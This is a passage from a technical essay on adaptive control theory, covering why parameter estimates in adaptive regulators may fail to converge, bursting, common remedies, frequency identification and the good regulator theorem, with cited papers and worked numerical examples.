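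Engineers freeze coefficients when they copy a tuned controller to other machines. Some algorithms nearly freeze their own coefficients over time, because their step size shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. Praly, Lin and Kumar (1989), in *A Robust Adaptive Minimum Variance Controller*, point out that proofs of optimal performance under noise rely on this vanishing step size, but a controller needs a non-vanishing one to keep adapting. After running for a long time, a regulator with a vanishing step size will respond to a new frequency much more slowly than it did when it was new.

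One can check a frozen regulator by evaluating the estimated polynomial at each frequency that the surroundings could produce during the regulator's working life. This check is still necessary when the present exosystem has been identified correctly. For example, if someone installs a new machine that vibrates at 3 rad/s, the correct estimate (5, 4) leaves an error of 2.5 per cent at that frequency, while the wrong estimate (10, 9) leaves none.

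### Does the objective need the true values?

Most adaptive controllers use certainty equivalence, meaning they compute the control as if the current estimates were the true values. Wrong estimates do no harm if the control formula happens to cancel the error. The best-known example comes from minimum-variance control, which aims to minimize the variance of a noisy output.

Consider the system

y(t+1) = ay(t) + bu(t) + w(t+1)

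with a = 1, b = 0.5 and unpredictable noise w. The best control is u = −(a/b)y = −2y, which cancels everything except the new noise. A controller with the estimates (1.6, 0.8) also computes u = −2y. It has both coefficients wrong by 60 per cent and performs optimally.

Becker, Kumar and Wei (1985), in *Adaptive control with the stochastic approximation algorithm*, proved that the estimates in such a controller converge to a random multiple of the true parameter vector, and that this multiple differs from one with positive probability. They assume that no lower-order controller also achieves minimum variance. Without that assumption, they show only that the control law approaches a minimum-variance law in a time-averaged sense. Praly and his co-authors explain that the control law uses only ratios of the estimates, so the unknown multiple cancels and the regulator converges to the optimal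 one.

In the example, the regressor is the vector (y, u), and the controller chooses u so that ây + b̂u = 0, which makes the regressor perpendicular to the estimate (â, b̂). The algorithm moves the estimate along the regressor, so every step is at right angles to the current estimate. These steps correct the estimate's direction, but by Pythagoras they can only make it longer. The true vector has length 1.12, so an estimate that starts out longer than that can never converge to it. This fits the finding of Becker and colleagues that in some cases the limit is wrong with probability one.

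How much a controller has to identify depends on the task, and the wrong estimates matter if the output has to follow a target y* instead of being regulated to zero. The right control is then u = (y* − y)/0.5, but a frozen controller with the estimates (1.6, 0.8) uses u = (y* − 1.6y)/0.8. The output settles around 0.625y* because tracking depends on the length of the estimate vector as well as its direction. Kumar and Praly (1987), in *Self-Tuning Trackers*, study the general version of this change. With correlated noise, optimal tracking requires coefficients of the noise model that regulation to zero does not, and they prove that the estimates converge to the true values if the target signal is rich enough. For targets that are not rich enough, such as a constant, they use a smaller controller that estimates only the combinations of noise coefficients it needs and still converges to the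 optimal control law.

### A cost on the control signal

The favourable result does not generally hold when the objective also penalises control effort. In *Will self-tuning occur for general cost criteria?*, Kumar (1984) analysed a quadratic cost that adds the variance of the input to that of the output. He argued that convergence to the optimal control law is specific to the minimum-variance criterion and should not be expected for general costs, except in special situations such as a long enough delay in the system.

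A small noise-free example shows what goes wrong. The system is x⁺ = x + u, where x⁺ is the next state, and the controller has to minimise the sum of x² + u² over all future steps. For a model x⁺ = ax + bu, write K for the lowest achievable cost from x = 1. It solves

K = 1 + a²K/(1 + b²K)

and the optimal control is u = −fx with f = abK/(1 + b²K). For the true values a = b = 1 this gives K² = K + 1, so K = 1.618 and f = 0.618.

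Now let the controller have the wrong model (1.771, 2). The same formulas give K = 1.683 and f = 0.771. The controller applies u = −0.771x and expects the next state to be 1.771 − 2 × 0.771 = 0.229 times the present one. In the real system the factor is 1 − 0.771 = 0.229. Every observation agrees with the prediction, so an estimator has no reason to change anything, yet the controller pays 4.0 per cent more than it has to. Other models fit just as well and cost more:

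| Model (a, b) | Gain f | Next state ÷ present state, predicted and actual | Cost from x = 1 | Excess over the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the truth | 0.618 | 0.382 | 1.618 | none |
| (1.771, 2) | 0.771 | 0.229 | 1.683 | 4.0% |
| (0.75, 0.25) | 0.333 | 0.667 | 2.000 | 23.6% |

Polderman (1986), in *A note on the structure of two subsets of the parameter space*, defines two sets of models. G contains the models that predict the closed loop correctly when the controller acts on them, including all three models in the table. If the estimate lands in G, he writes, "we will never change our minds about the system parameters". H contains the models that lead to the optimal control. Wrong estimates are harmless when G lies inside H, and Polderman cites minimum-variance control as one such case. The running example of regulation is another, as long as the disturbance stays the same.

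Polderman proves in *On the necessity of identifying the true parameter in adaptive LQ control* that, with a quadratic cost, the two sets have only the true system in common. This always holds in continuous time, and it holds in discrete time whenever the true matrix A is invertible. Lin, Kumar and Seidman had already proved it for systems with a single state in 1985. In the example, a model in both sets has the right gain, f = 0.618, and predicts the right closed-loop factor, c = 0.382. The cost is the sum of x² + u² along the trajectory, so it depends only on these two numbers, and the model also has K = 1.618. Minimising u² + K(ax + bu)² over u shows that the optimal gain always satisfies f = bKc. Therefore b = 1 and a = c + bf = 1, so the model is the true system.

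The controller must know more with a quadratic cost than in exact regulation, even though the set H of acceptable models is large. This is because the two problems differ in what can be learned from closed-loop data. In exact regulation, a wrong control leaves an error, which keeps the estimates changing. With a quadratic cost, the controller must balance state against control effort, and it can judge that balance only if it knows how the system would respond to inputs it is not applying. Polderman claims only that an estimation scheme that has reached G receives no further information that would move it, not that every scheme reaches G.

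Every wrong model in G predicts a higher cost than the true optimum, because its predicted cost equals the cost the controller actually incurs with the wrong gain. Campi and Kumar (1998), in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, use this fact for linear systems with noise by adding to the least-squares criterion a small term proportional to the optimal cost that each model predicts. Among models that fit equally well, the estimator then selects the one with the lowest predicted cost, which in the table is the true model. If a model predicts too low a cost, the controller acts on it and the data soon contradict it. The weight of the extra term has to grow without limit, but more slowly than log t so that it never overrides the data. They prove that the long-run average cost is then optimal. Daams and Polderman, in *Almost optimal adaptive LQ control*, keep the usual estimates and avoid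 the conflict by adding a time-varying gain to the control law.

### Estimates that stop because the control has stopped testing them

A controller can also settle on an action that yields no new information. In Jenkins and colleagues' example from the previous section, a bad estimate weakened the regressor and slowed learning. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, show that learning can stop permanently when there is noise.

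In the simplest case, a decision maker chooses x and observes y = θx plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. The decision maker sets the next action to x = θ̂ − 1, where θ̂ is the least-squares estimate of θ. The true θ is 2.5, so the right action is 1.5. If the estimate equals 1, the rule gives x = 0, the observation is pure noise, and the estimate does not change. An estimate close to 1 gives a small x, so later observations carry little information and hardly correct it. In 2,000 simulated runs of 10,000 periods, about 20 per cent of the estimates converged to 1, and they were still there after 30,000 periods.

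Keskin and Zeevi prove that the estimate converges to the truth if the sum of x² grows without limit, and to the uninformative value if the sum stays finite. The second outcome has positive probability whenever the estimate is allowed to take that value. A changing environment does not necessarily help. When they let θ move up and down between 2.5 and 4.5, about a fifth of the runs still converged to 1. Restricting the allowed estimates to exclude the uninformative value does help, as does limiting how far back the estimator's data go.

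In their medical example, a physician knows how patients respond to the current dose of a drug and wants to learn how the response changes with the dose. Prescribing the current dose doesn't reveal this, so if the estimates lead the physician back to that dose, the physician may keep prescribing it even if another would be better.

In this case both the estimate and the action are wrong, which is worse than minimum-variance control, where the estimate is off by a random multiple but the action is still right. This case also differs from the running example, where a bad control cannot remove the signal at 1 rad/s. The danger is greatest when the controller creates most of the variation it learns from.

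### Can noise or unmodelled dynamics move the estimates?

The wrong estimates discussed so far stay constant, but disturbances that the model leaves out can move them until the loop becomes unstable. The output then briefly grows large and settles again, which control engineers call bursting. In *On the Global Dynamics of Adaptive Systems* (1993), España and Praly credit Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) with first showing bursting, and they analyse an example small enough to follow by hand.

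The system is y(t+1) = ay(t) + u(t) + d with a constant disturbance d that the controller's model omits. The control is u = −θ̂y + r, where r is the target. Write p = θ̂ − a for the coefficient error. With the target at zero, the loop and the adaptation law become

y(t+1) = −p(t)y(t) + d

p(t+1) = p(t) + y(t)y(t+1) / (1 + y(t)²)

The loop is stable while p lies between −1 and 1. A burst then develops as follows.

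1. While p stays in the stable range, y settles near d/(1 + p). Successive outputs have the same sign, their product is positive, and p rises at every step by about d²/(1 + p)².
2. Once p exceeds 1, each step multiplies any deviation by a factor below −1. The output alternates in sign and grows.
3. Successive outputs now have opposite signs, so p falls. When y is large, the update divides p by about 1 + y², which takes θ̂ almost to its true value in one step. The burst has supplied the excitation that was missing, and beside such large signals d is negligible.
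4. The output decays to near d, and the drift begins again.

With d² = 0.005, as in their simulations, p takes about 470 steps to drift from 0 to the limit at 1. If the disturbance is a tenth as large, the drift takes a hundred times longer. The output falls from 0.071 to 0.035 during the drift, so an operator would see performance improve until the loop loses stability.

In *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, Åström treats nearly the same loop but with a non-zero target r. Under a disturbance d, it has an equilibrium at which the output is exactly on target while the estimate is wrong by d/r. In his example the target is 1, the disturbance 0.9 and the true coefficient 1.5, so the estimate settles at 2.4. The feedback multiplies small deviations by −d/r, so the equilibrium becomes unstable when the disturbance is about as large as the target. With his adaptation settings, the output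 bursts repeatedly once d exceeds 0.95, even though a state with zero error exists. España and Praly reach a similar conclusion from the ratio r/d. They expect no bursts when the ratio is above 1. Between 0 and 1, bursts may occur but seem to give way to a regular oscillation, and between −1 and 0 they can continue indefinitely. España and Praly stress that a persistently exciting reference does not prevent bursts if it has too little energy compared with the disturbance.

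Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, shows that bursting can occur with any adaptive algorithm that finds the true parameters under persistent excitation. Suppose the data obey y = wᵀθ + d, where w is the regressor, θ is the true parameter vector and d is a bounded disturbance. For any wrong value θ₀, the term wᵀ(θ₀ − θ) is within the disturbance bound if w is small enough. A disturbance equal to that term makes the data satisfy y = wᵀθ₀ exactly, so under persistent excitation the algorithm must converge to θ₀. After that, a large w in an unfavourable direction causes a burst. A smaller disturbance does not reduce the worst burst, because w can shrink with it while the estimates drift.

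His simulation applies this recipe to an integrator that must follow a reference model. For 85 time units the reference is weak, and a spring-like disturbance draws the feedback coefficient from its correct value of −1 towards 4. Then the disturbance vanishes and the reference jumps to 1 for 15 units. The loop is unstable with a coefficient near 4, so the output bursts. The bursts continue when the cycle repeats.

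Noise can cause bursts even without a slow drift. The noise enters the loop's coefficients through the adaptation law, so the loop becomes a linear system with randomly varying coefficients. Åström studies the simplest such system, with one state that decays at unit rate on average. The state's mean is always stable, but its variance becomes infinite once the intensity of the coefficient noise exceeds 2, and the state makes occasional large excursions.

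None of these examples contains an over-modelled internal model, and they do not establish that one would burst. For the running example, a short calculation suggests where weak noise would take the estimates. Let the noise enter the plant together with u, and let adaptation be slow. The sum θ̂₁ + θ̂₂ changes at the rate γe(η₁ + η₃), and the noise now drives both factors. For an estimate (β + 1, β) on the zero-error line, the average of their product is a negative multiple of

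∫ S(ω)(1 − ω²)²(β − ω²) / |D(jω)|² dω

where S is the noise spectrum and D(s) = s p̂(s) + k(s + 1)⁴ is the closed-loop polynomial. The noise therefore pushes β towards a weighted average of ω², which is always positive. For white noise and a large k this average is close to 1, and the estimate ends up near (2, 1). The drift therefore leads away from the unstable end of the line, where β is large and negative. But it also ruins a correct estimate: a regulator that had reached (5, 4) would gradually lose the 2 rad/s part of its model while that frequency was absent. Unmodelled plant dynamics could change the result, because they shift the phase between the error and the filter states.

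### The usual remedies and what they cost

Projection keeps the estimates within a region that the designer knows contains the true values. In the running example, if the designer knows that the second frequency lies between 0.5 and 3 rad/s, then β lies between 0.25 and 9. If the estimate stays on that part of the line and the 2 rad/s disturbance appears, a frozen regulator has an error of at most 3.3 per cent of the new component. The estimates can still drift inside the region. Tsakalis proves that the worst burst in the estimation error is proportional to the distance from the true values to the farthest point of the region, so the benefit of projection is limited by the designer's prior knowledge. Bursting still occurred in his simulation with projection because the region included destabilising values.

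Leakage adds a term such as −σθ̂ to the adaptation law, which continually pulls the estimates towards zero or another chosen point. This stops slow drift, but it also acts when the estimates are right. In the running example with k = 17, γ = 10 and σ = 0.001, the pull towards (0, 0) holds the estimate slightly off the zero-error line and leaves a permanent error of about 0.04 per cent of A. That error may be acceptable, but it is harder to accept that the second frequency fades from the model after the 2 rad/s disturbance stops, with a time constant of 1/σ, or about 17 minutes.

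A dead zone switches adaptation off while the error is below a threshold, on the assumption that small errors are mostly noise. España and Praly show that, in their example, a dead zone reliably keeps the estimate out of the unstable range only if it is at least as wide as the disturbance and the target added together, so a designer who has no upper limit for the disturbance cannot choose the width safely. Tsakalis set the threshold at 0.6 against a disturbance of at most 0.5. The bursts became much smaller, but the error now reached almost 2 in the phases with a large reference. A dead zone can also prevent useful learning. In the running example with k = 17 and a threshold of 2 per cent of A, the regulator could stay at (0, 0) and never acquire an internal model.

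Dead zones also fail if the true coefficients drift while the signals are weak. The error then stays small, so adaptation stays off, and the accumulated difference between the true and estimated coefficients appears all at once when the signals return. Tsakalis proves that, without excitation, a broad class of algorithms has this limitation, with or without a dead zone, however slowly the coefficients change.

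He obtained better results by shrinking the projection region during operation. A second estimator computes which coefficient values are still consistent with all the measurements and a known bound on the noise, and the first estimator must stay within that set. After an initial burst, the data excluded most of the destabilising values, later bursts were small, and the error tended to zero whenever the disturbance was absent. The bound must hold at every instant, including during transients. If it is wrong, there may be no coefficient values consistent with all the measurements, and the algorithm then has to start again. The method also works only for plants with constant coefficients.

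Unmodelled dynamics require another precaution because the signals they add can grow with the input and output. Praly and colleagues divide the regressor and the prediction error by a running measure of signal size, which keeps the effect of the unmodelled dynamics bounded. Together with projection and limits on the adaptation gain, this gives mean-square stability for every plant close enough to an ideal one, even when the gain does not vanish. They leave open whether controllers without these modifications might already be robust. A reviewer of Anderson's paper objected that the algorithms in a 1981 book by Fomin, Fradkov and Yakubovich do not show bursting.

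These remedies limit how far the estimates can move or how much harm they do, but they do not supply the missing information. *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* instead proposes removing the cause by adding input signals with rich spectra.

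## Making the estimates converge when they must

When the task requires correct coefficients, the designer can estimate fewer of them, extract more information from the existing signals, or add new signals.

### Counting the active frequencies

The easiest step is to remove surplus coefficients. Only the 1 rad/s frequency is active in the running example, and one sinusoid is enough to determine the single coefficient of the model s² + θ₁. With an adaptation rate of γ = 0.1, the gradient estimator converges to θ₁ = 1 with a time constant of 20 seconds.

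Designers rarely know the number of active frequencies in advance, but they can obtain it from the data. Suppose there are at most M, and let the regressor φ consist of r and its first M − 1 even derivatives. The long-run average of φφᵀ then has as many non-zero eigenvalues as there are active frequencies. In the running example, where φ = (r″, r), the eigenvalues are 1 and 0, so one frequency is active. Noise makes the zero eigenvalue positive, so in practice designers need to count only the eigenvalues above a threshold, which can miss a weak component.

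Marino and Santosuosso (2007), in *Regulation of linear systems with unknown exosystems of uncertain order*, designed a continuous-time regulator that needs only an upper bound on the exosystem's order and whose frequency estimates converge exponentially. A digital processor can only approximate such an algorithm, which leaves an error of unpredictable size. In 2011 Marino and Santosuosso therefore designed a version for sampled signals, in which a sinusoid that advances by ω radians per sample satisfies

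δ(k+1) − 2cos(ω)δ(k) + δ(k−1) = 0

Each sinusoid adds one unknown coefficient. A filter uses the plant model to remove the effect of the control from the measured error, and further filters turn the result into a regression with m coefficients. If m equals the number of active sinusoids, the regressor is persistently exciting and the estimates converge exponentially. An online detector supplies m. A separate fixed compensator handles modes the designer already knows, such as a constant offset, so the estimator does not need coefficients for them. But fast sampling makes the coefficients hard to tell apart. At ten samples per second, 2cos(ω) is 1.9900 for 1 rad/s and 1.9879 for 1.1 rad/s.

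This approach depends on the detector counting the components correctly. If it misses one, the regulator is under-modelled, and if it counts one too many, the zero-error set is a line again. Even with a correct count, the regulator does not account for new frequencies. With k = 17 and the model frozen at s² + 1, a new component at 2 rad/s causes an error of 3.7 per cent, slightly more than the 3.4 per cent under the wrong estimate (0.5, −0.5).

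### Letting the loop settle between updates

The filters of Marino and Santosuosso require an exact plant model. The 2019 design by Bin and colleagues can tolerate errors in that model, as long as its stabilising controller keeps the loop stable for every internal model the identifier may select. The design updates the internal model only at intervals and lets the loop settle in between.

Between updates the coefficients are constant and the loop is linear. Once its transients have died away, every signal in it oscillates only at the exosystem's frequencies, even if the internal model has other frequencies. Suppose that both oscillators of the running example are active and that the model's coefficients are (10, 9). In this design the error drives the internal model directly. With only even powers, the model's first state z obeys

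z⁽⁴⁾ + 10z″ + 9z = e

In the settled loop z contains 1 and 2 rad/s but not 3 rad/s, and therefore satisfies

z⁽⁴⁾ + 5z″ + 4z = 0

The identifier has z and z″, and calculates z⁽⁴⁾ as e − 10z″ − 9z, so it doesn't need to differentiate anything. A least-squares fit gives (5, 4). The wrong coefficients have changed the amplitudes in z but not the relation between its derivatives. Because z keeps oscillating when the error is zero, the identifier can also keep learning then.

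Bin and colleagues prove that all signals stay bounded if the updates are far enough apart. If the samples are also persistently exciting and the model is large enough to represent the whole exosystem, the estimates become correct and the error tends to zero. Small disturbances that the model omits cause an error at most proportional to their size. The necessary interval between updates depends on the level of excitation, which the designer does not know beforehand.

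In their simulation, a non-minimum-phase plant has two regulated outputs, and the exosystem produces a constant and sinusoids at 1 and 2 rad/s. The identifier updates five coefficients every 30 seconds. Each update adds only two equations, one per output, so the data cannot determine all five coefficients until the third update, after 90 seconds. Each update also reduces the weight of old data by a tenth, which halves it in about 200 seconds.

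If only 1 rad/s is active, the least-squares problem has a line of solutions. The identifier uses a pseudoinverse, which picks the smallest coefficients on that line. These are (0.5, −0.5), the same wrong answer the gradient estimator reaches from (0, 0). A pseudoinverse can also jump when an eigenvalue of the data matrix is close to zero, so a slight disturbance here may change the estimate a lot.

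### Identifying from a signal that the control cannot affect

The identifier does not have to wait for the loop to settle if it works on a signal that is independent of the control. For the first-order plant de/dt = u − r, the controller can run an observer with state ξ:

dξ/dt = u + L(e − ξ), with L > 0

Subtracting this from the plant equation gives an equation for the residual ρ = e − ξ:

dρ/dt = −Lρ − r

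The control signal has cancelled, and ρ oscillates at the frequencies of r even while the regulator holds e at zero.

The Fourier procedure of Li and Weiss, outlined earlier, searches such a residual for peaks within a known frequency band. It repeats the following steps on blocks of data, each twice as long as the last:

1. Pass the residual through a low-pass filter, which smooths the noise without removing any frequency completely.
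2. Subtract the block's mean and compute a Fourier coefficient at every point of a frequency grid. The grid becomes four times finer with each block.
3. Find the largest coefficient. If it exceeds a threshold, record its frequency and discard all grid points within a certain distance, so as not to count the same peak twice.
4. Repeat step 3 until no remaining coefficient exceeds the threshold. The number of recorded frequencies is the estimated count.
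5. Resize the controller's filter to match the count, and solve a set of linear equations for the gains that cancel these frequencies. Scale the gains down if they exceed a fixed limit.

The count becomes reliable because the threshold falls more slowly than the noise. When the block length doubles, a typical noise coefficient shrinks by a factor of 1.41 and the threshold by a factor of only 1.19, while the coefficient of a real sinusoid tends to a fixed non-zero value. Eventually the threshold lies above the noise at every grid point and below every real peak.

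For Gaussian noise, Li and Weiss prove that, with probability one, the count is wrong in only finitely many blocks. The frequency errors shrink faster than the inverse of the block length. The mean-square tracking error approaches that of a regulator that had the right frequencies from the start, if the gain limit is high enough for the ideal controller. But the block after which the count stays correct is random, and an operator cannot tell from the data whether it has passed.

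*Asymptotic regulation without correct identification of the exosystem* simulates an unstable plant whose output must follow 1 + cos 0.8t + 0.6 cos 3.2t for 400 seconds. The search band runs from 0.5 to 3.5 rad/s, and the controller updates at 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 seconds. The ideal gain has a norm of 339, below the chosen limit of 500. For measurement noise of strength δ, the theory predicts a long-run mean-square error of 7.38δ², so δ = 0.05 gives a typical error of 0.14. The paper compares these predictions with averages over 50 runs at each noise level.

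Their formulas also show how slowly the search sharpens. The last row is for a block that would end long after the simulation.

| Block ends at | Block length | Grid frequencies | Threshold | Distance discarded around a peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 s | 8 s | 257 | 0.075 | 3 rad/s |
| 256 s | 128 s | 65,537 | 0.038 | 1.5 rad/s |
| 4,096 s | 2,048 s | 16.8 million | 0.019 | 0.75 rad/s |

With these settings, the procedure cannot record both 0.8 and 3.2 rad/s before the update at 64 seconds. If the frequencies were 1 and 2 rad/s, it would need 2,048 seconds. A smaller starting distance can still satisfy the conditions of the proof, but the procedure might then count a peak twice in the short early blocks.

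The growing blocks also delay the response to change. If a new frequency appeared after 24 hours, the controller would not react until the block ended, about 12 hours later. By then the grid would contain 17 billion frequencies, so any long run needs the cap on block length that Li and Weiss suggest. With a cap, the threshold stops falling. At a cap of 128 seconds, a 2 rad/s component with amplitude below about 0.11 in the residual's external signal could go undetected forever. The proof of eventual correctness then no longer applies.

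The method also relies on an accurate plant model. If the true plant were de/dt = 1.1u − r, the residual equation would gain the term 0.1u. Once the loop settles, u has the same frequencies as the exosystem, so the procedure might still find them, but the proof does not cover this case.

Li and Weiss stress that they aim to identify the active set, not necessarily the whole exosystem. In the running example, the procedure returns a count of one, which is enough for the regulator at present but does not show that the exosystem contains only one oscillator.

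### Adding a probing signal

If the existing signals contain too little information for the estimates to converge, a designer can add a probe to the control signal. This can help estimate unknown coefficients in the plant but not in the exosystem, which the control signal does not affect.

Suppose the designer of the running example adds a probe signal, sin 3t, to u before it reaches the plant, while the filter still receives u without the probe. The regulator must then cancel the probe too, so the required input contains frequencies of 1 and 3 rad/s. With k = 17 and slow adaptation, the estimates settle at (10, 9) if they start close enough. The error vanishes and the regressor passes the excitation test, but the model's 3 rad/s frequency comes from the probe rather than the exosystem.

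A probe does help identify a plant. In the earlier example with a quadratic cost, the wrong model (1.771, 2) predicts every observation correctly as long as the controller follows its own control law. If the controller adds v to the control signal, the model predicts that the next state will change by 2v, but it changes by v, so a single step reveals the error. Under the optimal gain, a random probe with standard deviation σ adds 2.618σ² to the average cost per step for as long as it continues. Halving σ divides this added cost by four, but the probe also provides information four times more slowly.

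One might let the probe fade as the prediction error falls. Oveissi and Goel (2026), in *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence*, object that the prediction error can vanish while the coefficients are still wrong. Earlier schemes of this kind therefore keep a permanent minimum amplitude. Oveissi and Goel instead use the covariance matrix of a recursive least-squares estimator. The inverse of this matrix is its starting value plus the sum of φφᵀ over all past steps, so its largest eigenvalue p stays large while any direction lacks data. They set the probe's amplitude to

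σ = σ₀(p/p₀)^β, with 0 < β < 1

where σ₀ and p₀ are the starting values. If learning stalls in some direction, p stops falling and so does the probe. They prove that, with probability one, the amplitude tends to zero and the estimates converge to the true coefficients. The proof assumes a stable plant without noise and a bounded main input that does not depend on the measurements, so it does not cover a regulator in a feedback loop.

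The paper's example has six unknown coefficients, but its main input has two sinusoids instead of the necessary three. The estimates do not converge without a probe. They converge with a constant probe of amplitude 0.5, or with one that starts at 0.5 and fades with β = 0.8.

The drawback is slow convergence. If the probe supplies all the information in the weakest direction, 1/p grows at a rate proportional to σ². For β = 0.8, the probe's amplitude then falls roughly as the number of steps to the power −0.31, so reducing it tenfold takes about 1,800 times as many steps. Because p never rises in this algorithm, the probe also doesn't grow again if the plant changes later.

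Oveissi and Goel argue that the amplitude must fall more slowly than p, so they require β < 1. I doubt that this condition is necessary, since the same rough calculation gives convergence for every positive β. They simulated β = 1.2 and 1.8 and report that σ/p tended to zero, which under their law can happen only if p also tends to zero.

### Reusing old data and data from elsewhere

Persistence of excitation requires informative signals in every time window, but a single short informative period may already provide enough data for the estimates to converge. Cao and colleagues review methods that require excitation only over a finite interval. In one of them, concurrent learning, the estimator stores selected samples and keeps correcting its coefficients against them as well as the newest data.

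Suppose that r = sin t + sin 2t during an early test, and that the 2 rad/s component then stops. Two stored samples are enough:

| Time of sample | r″ | r | r⁽⁴⁾ | Condition on the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π/2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − θ₁ + θ₂ = 0 |
| π/4 | −4.71 | 1.71 | 16.71 | 16.71 − 4.71θ₁ + 1.71θ₂ = 0 |

The only solution is (5, 4). If the estimator gives each stored sample the same weight as the current data and γ = 0.1, the coefficient error decays with a time constant of at most 30 seconds, even though the current signal contains only the 1 rad/s frequency. The stored samples also counteract the slow drift that noise can cause along the zero-error line.

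However, errors in stored samples do not average out. If the fourth derivative in the second sample is 6 per cent too large, the estimates converge to (5.33, 4.33), which puts the second frequency at 2.08 rad/s. Samples can also become out of date. If the second component returns at 3 rad/s, the old samples keep pulling the estimates towards (5, 4), so the designer needs a rule for discarding them.

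A related method, dynamic regressor extension and mixing, combines several filtered versions of the regression into a separate equation for each coefficient. The same determinant multiplies the unknown coefficient in every equation. If 1 rad/s is the only frequency that has ever been active, this determinant is zero once the transients have gone, and the equations contain no information about the coefficients.

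Cao and colleagues' own algorithm keeps the prior values in unexcited directions. To find those directions, it stores a fading sum of φφᵀ and calculates at regular intervals which directions are missing from it. In the running example, with a prior estimate of (6, 4), it converges to (5.5, 4.5), which preserves the prior's sum of 10. It also calculates a matrix that shows which combinations of coefficients the data support.

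In the simulation with six unknown coefficients, a single sinusoid gave only two constraints. With three sinusoids in the input, every estimate comes within about 0.04 of its true value after 30 seconds. The algorithm has to treat small singular values as zero, so strong noise can make it impossible to separate the excited directions accurately from the unexcited ones.

Data in the missing directions may be available at another site. Cao and colleagues let several estimators with the same unknown coefficients exchange estimates with their neighbours. Each estimator uses its own data in its excited directions and moves towards its neighbours' estimates in the rest. They prove that, without noise, all the estimates converge to the correct values if the excited directions together cover the whole space and information can travel from every estimator to every other. Suppose two machines have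 the same pair of oscillators, but only 1 rad/s is active at one machine and only 2 rad/s at the other. The first machine gives θ₁ − θ₂ = 1 and the second gives 4θ₁ − θ₂ = 16, so together they determine (θ₁, θ₂) = (5, 4). This result depends on both machines having the same coefficients.

### What no method can recover

No method can learn a frequency that does not affect its data. The exosystem of the running example sends the same signal to the plant as one with oscillators at 1 and 3 rad/s, because the second oscillator is at rest in both and the controller cannot set it in motion. For any choice of control law, probe and noise, the two exosystems therefore produce identical measurements.

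An algorithm that calculates its estimates from these measurements must return the same answer for both exosystems, so it is wrong for at least one of them. A longer run does not help. A statistical method does not help either, because the data are equally probable under both exosystems and so leave the odds between them unchanged. This argument does not apply to an oscillator with a tiny amplitude, because the signals then differ.

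An engineer who needs the silent frequency has to find it outside the current run, for example in old recordings or the data sheet of the machine that produces it. The engineer could also act on the exosystem directly by switching the second machine on. If the oscillator is running but a mount blocks its vibration, a sensor on the machine's side of the mount would pick up the 2 rad/s signal that the regulator cannot detect.

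## What theorems say about inferring a model from successful behaviour

Two exosystems that differ only in the frequency of a silent oscillator, 2 rad/s in one and 3 rad/s in the other, produce the same data, so zero error cannot prove that a regulator's model has the right frequency. People cite several theorems for the claim that anything that succeeds must contain a model of its surroundings. These theorems are consistent with the example, because some have a premise that excludes it and others use "model" in a sense weak enough to include it.

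### The good regulator theorem

The best-known claim is the title of a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. In their set-up, S is the random state of the system, R is the regulator's action, and the outcome Z is a fixed function of S and R. The regulator observes S and chooses R with probability P(R|S). Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it makes Z as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimises the Shannon entropy of Z, and uses no unnecessary randomness.

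Suppose that the state S is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, that the regulator chooses its action R from the same three numbers, and that the outcome is Z = S + R. A regulator with R = −S always produces Z = 0, so the entropy of Z is zero. If it instead picks −1 or 0 with equal probability whenever S = 1, Z is 0 with probability 5/6 and 1 with probability 1/6, and the entropy is 0.65 bits. Moving probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always lowers the entropy, so a regulator that mixes actions with different outcomes in the same state cannot be optimal. An optimal regulator could still mix actions with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby exclude this as unnecessary complexity. R must therefore be a function of S.

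The proof shows only this, and although Conant and Ashby call the function a model, it can be constant. If Z = R whatever S is, a regulator that always chooses 0 meets both conditions, and its action carries no information about the system. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the proof also covers only regulators without unnecessary complexity, despite the word "every" in Conant and Ashby's title. They credit Baez and Wentworth with noticing such problems earlier in blog posts.

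Low entropy is also a strange measure of success, since a thermostat that holds a bedroom at exactly 2 °C every night would count as good. The theorem does not cover the controller in the running example, because the regulator in the proof reads the system's state directly, while this controller measures only the error, which is the outcome itself.

### Many possible tasks and a limited memory

In Wentworth's repair, the regulator first receives data X about the system and stores a summary M. It then loses access to X and receives a second input Y, which determines its task. It must choose its action using only M and Y.

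M is equivalent to the conditional distribution P(S|X), which is all the information X contains about S, when three conditions hold. The regulator must be optimal on every task. M must contain no more information than that requires. The tasks must be varied enough that, whenever two values of X imply different probabilities for S, the best action differs on at least one task.

A small example shows why the variety matters. Let S be 0 or 1, and let X imply a probability of 0.2, 0.6 or 0.9 that S = 1. If the only task is to guess S, the best guess is 0 at 0.2 and 1 at either 0.6 or 0.9, so one bit of memory is enough. Suppose the regulator can also take a bet that wins one unit if S = 1 and loses three if S = 0. The bet is worth taking only if the probability exceeds 0.75, so the regulator must also remember whether it was 0.6 or 0.9.

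Requiring M to be minimal only excludes surplus information. Even without this requirement, M would have to contain the distribution, because the best actions depend on it and X is no longer available. A regulator that could observe X again when the task arrives would not need to store a model.

"Model" here means a state of knowledge, which is limited by the data. If S included both frequencies of the running example and X were a recording of the 1 rad/s run, the best possible M would contain nothing about the frequency absent from that run beyond the designer's prior assumptions. The argument also requires exact optimality, so it gives no estimate of how good a nearly optimal regulator's model must be.

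### Success against a whole class of signals

In *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, Sontag considers a system with input u(t) and output y(t). For every input in some class and every initial state, the system's state must stay bounded and y must tend to zero. An exosystem generates the inputs, and its trajectories must keep returning close to where they started, as sinusoids do.

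Sontag also assumes signal detection, which means that some derivative of the output responds at once to a change in the input, whatever the state. This excludes systems whose output is constant regardless of the input. Nonlinear systems must also meet two technical conditions that linear systems always satisfy.

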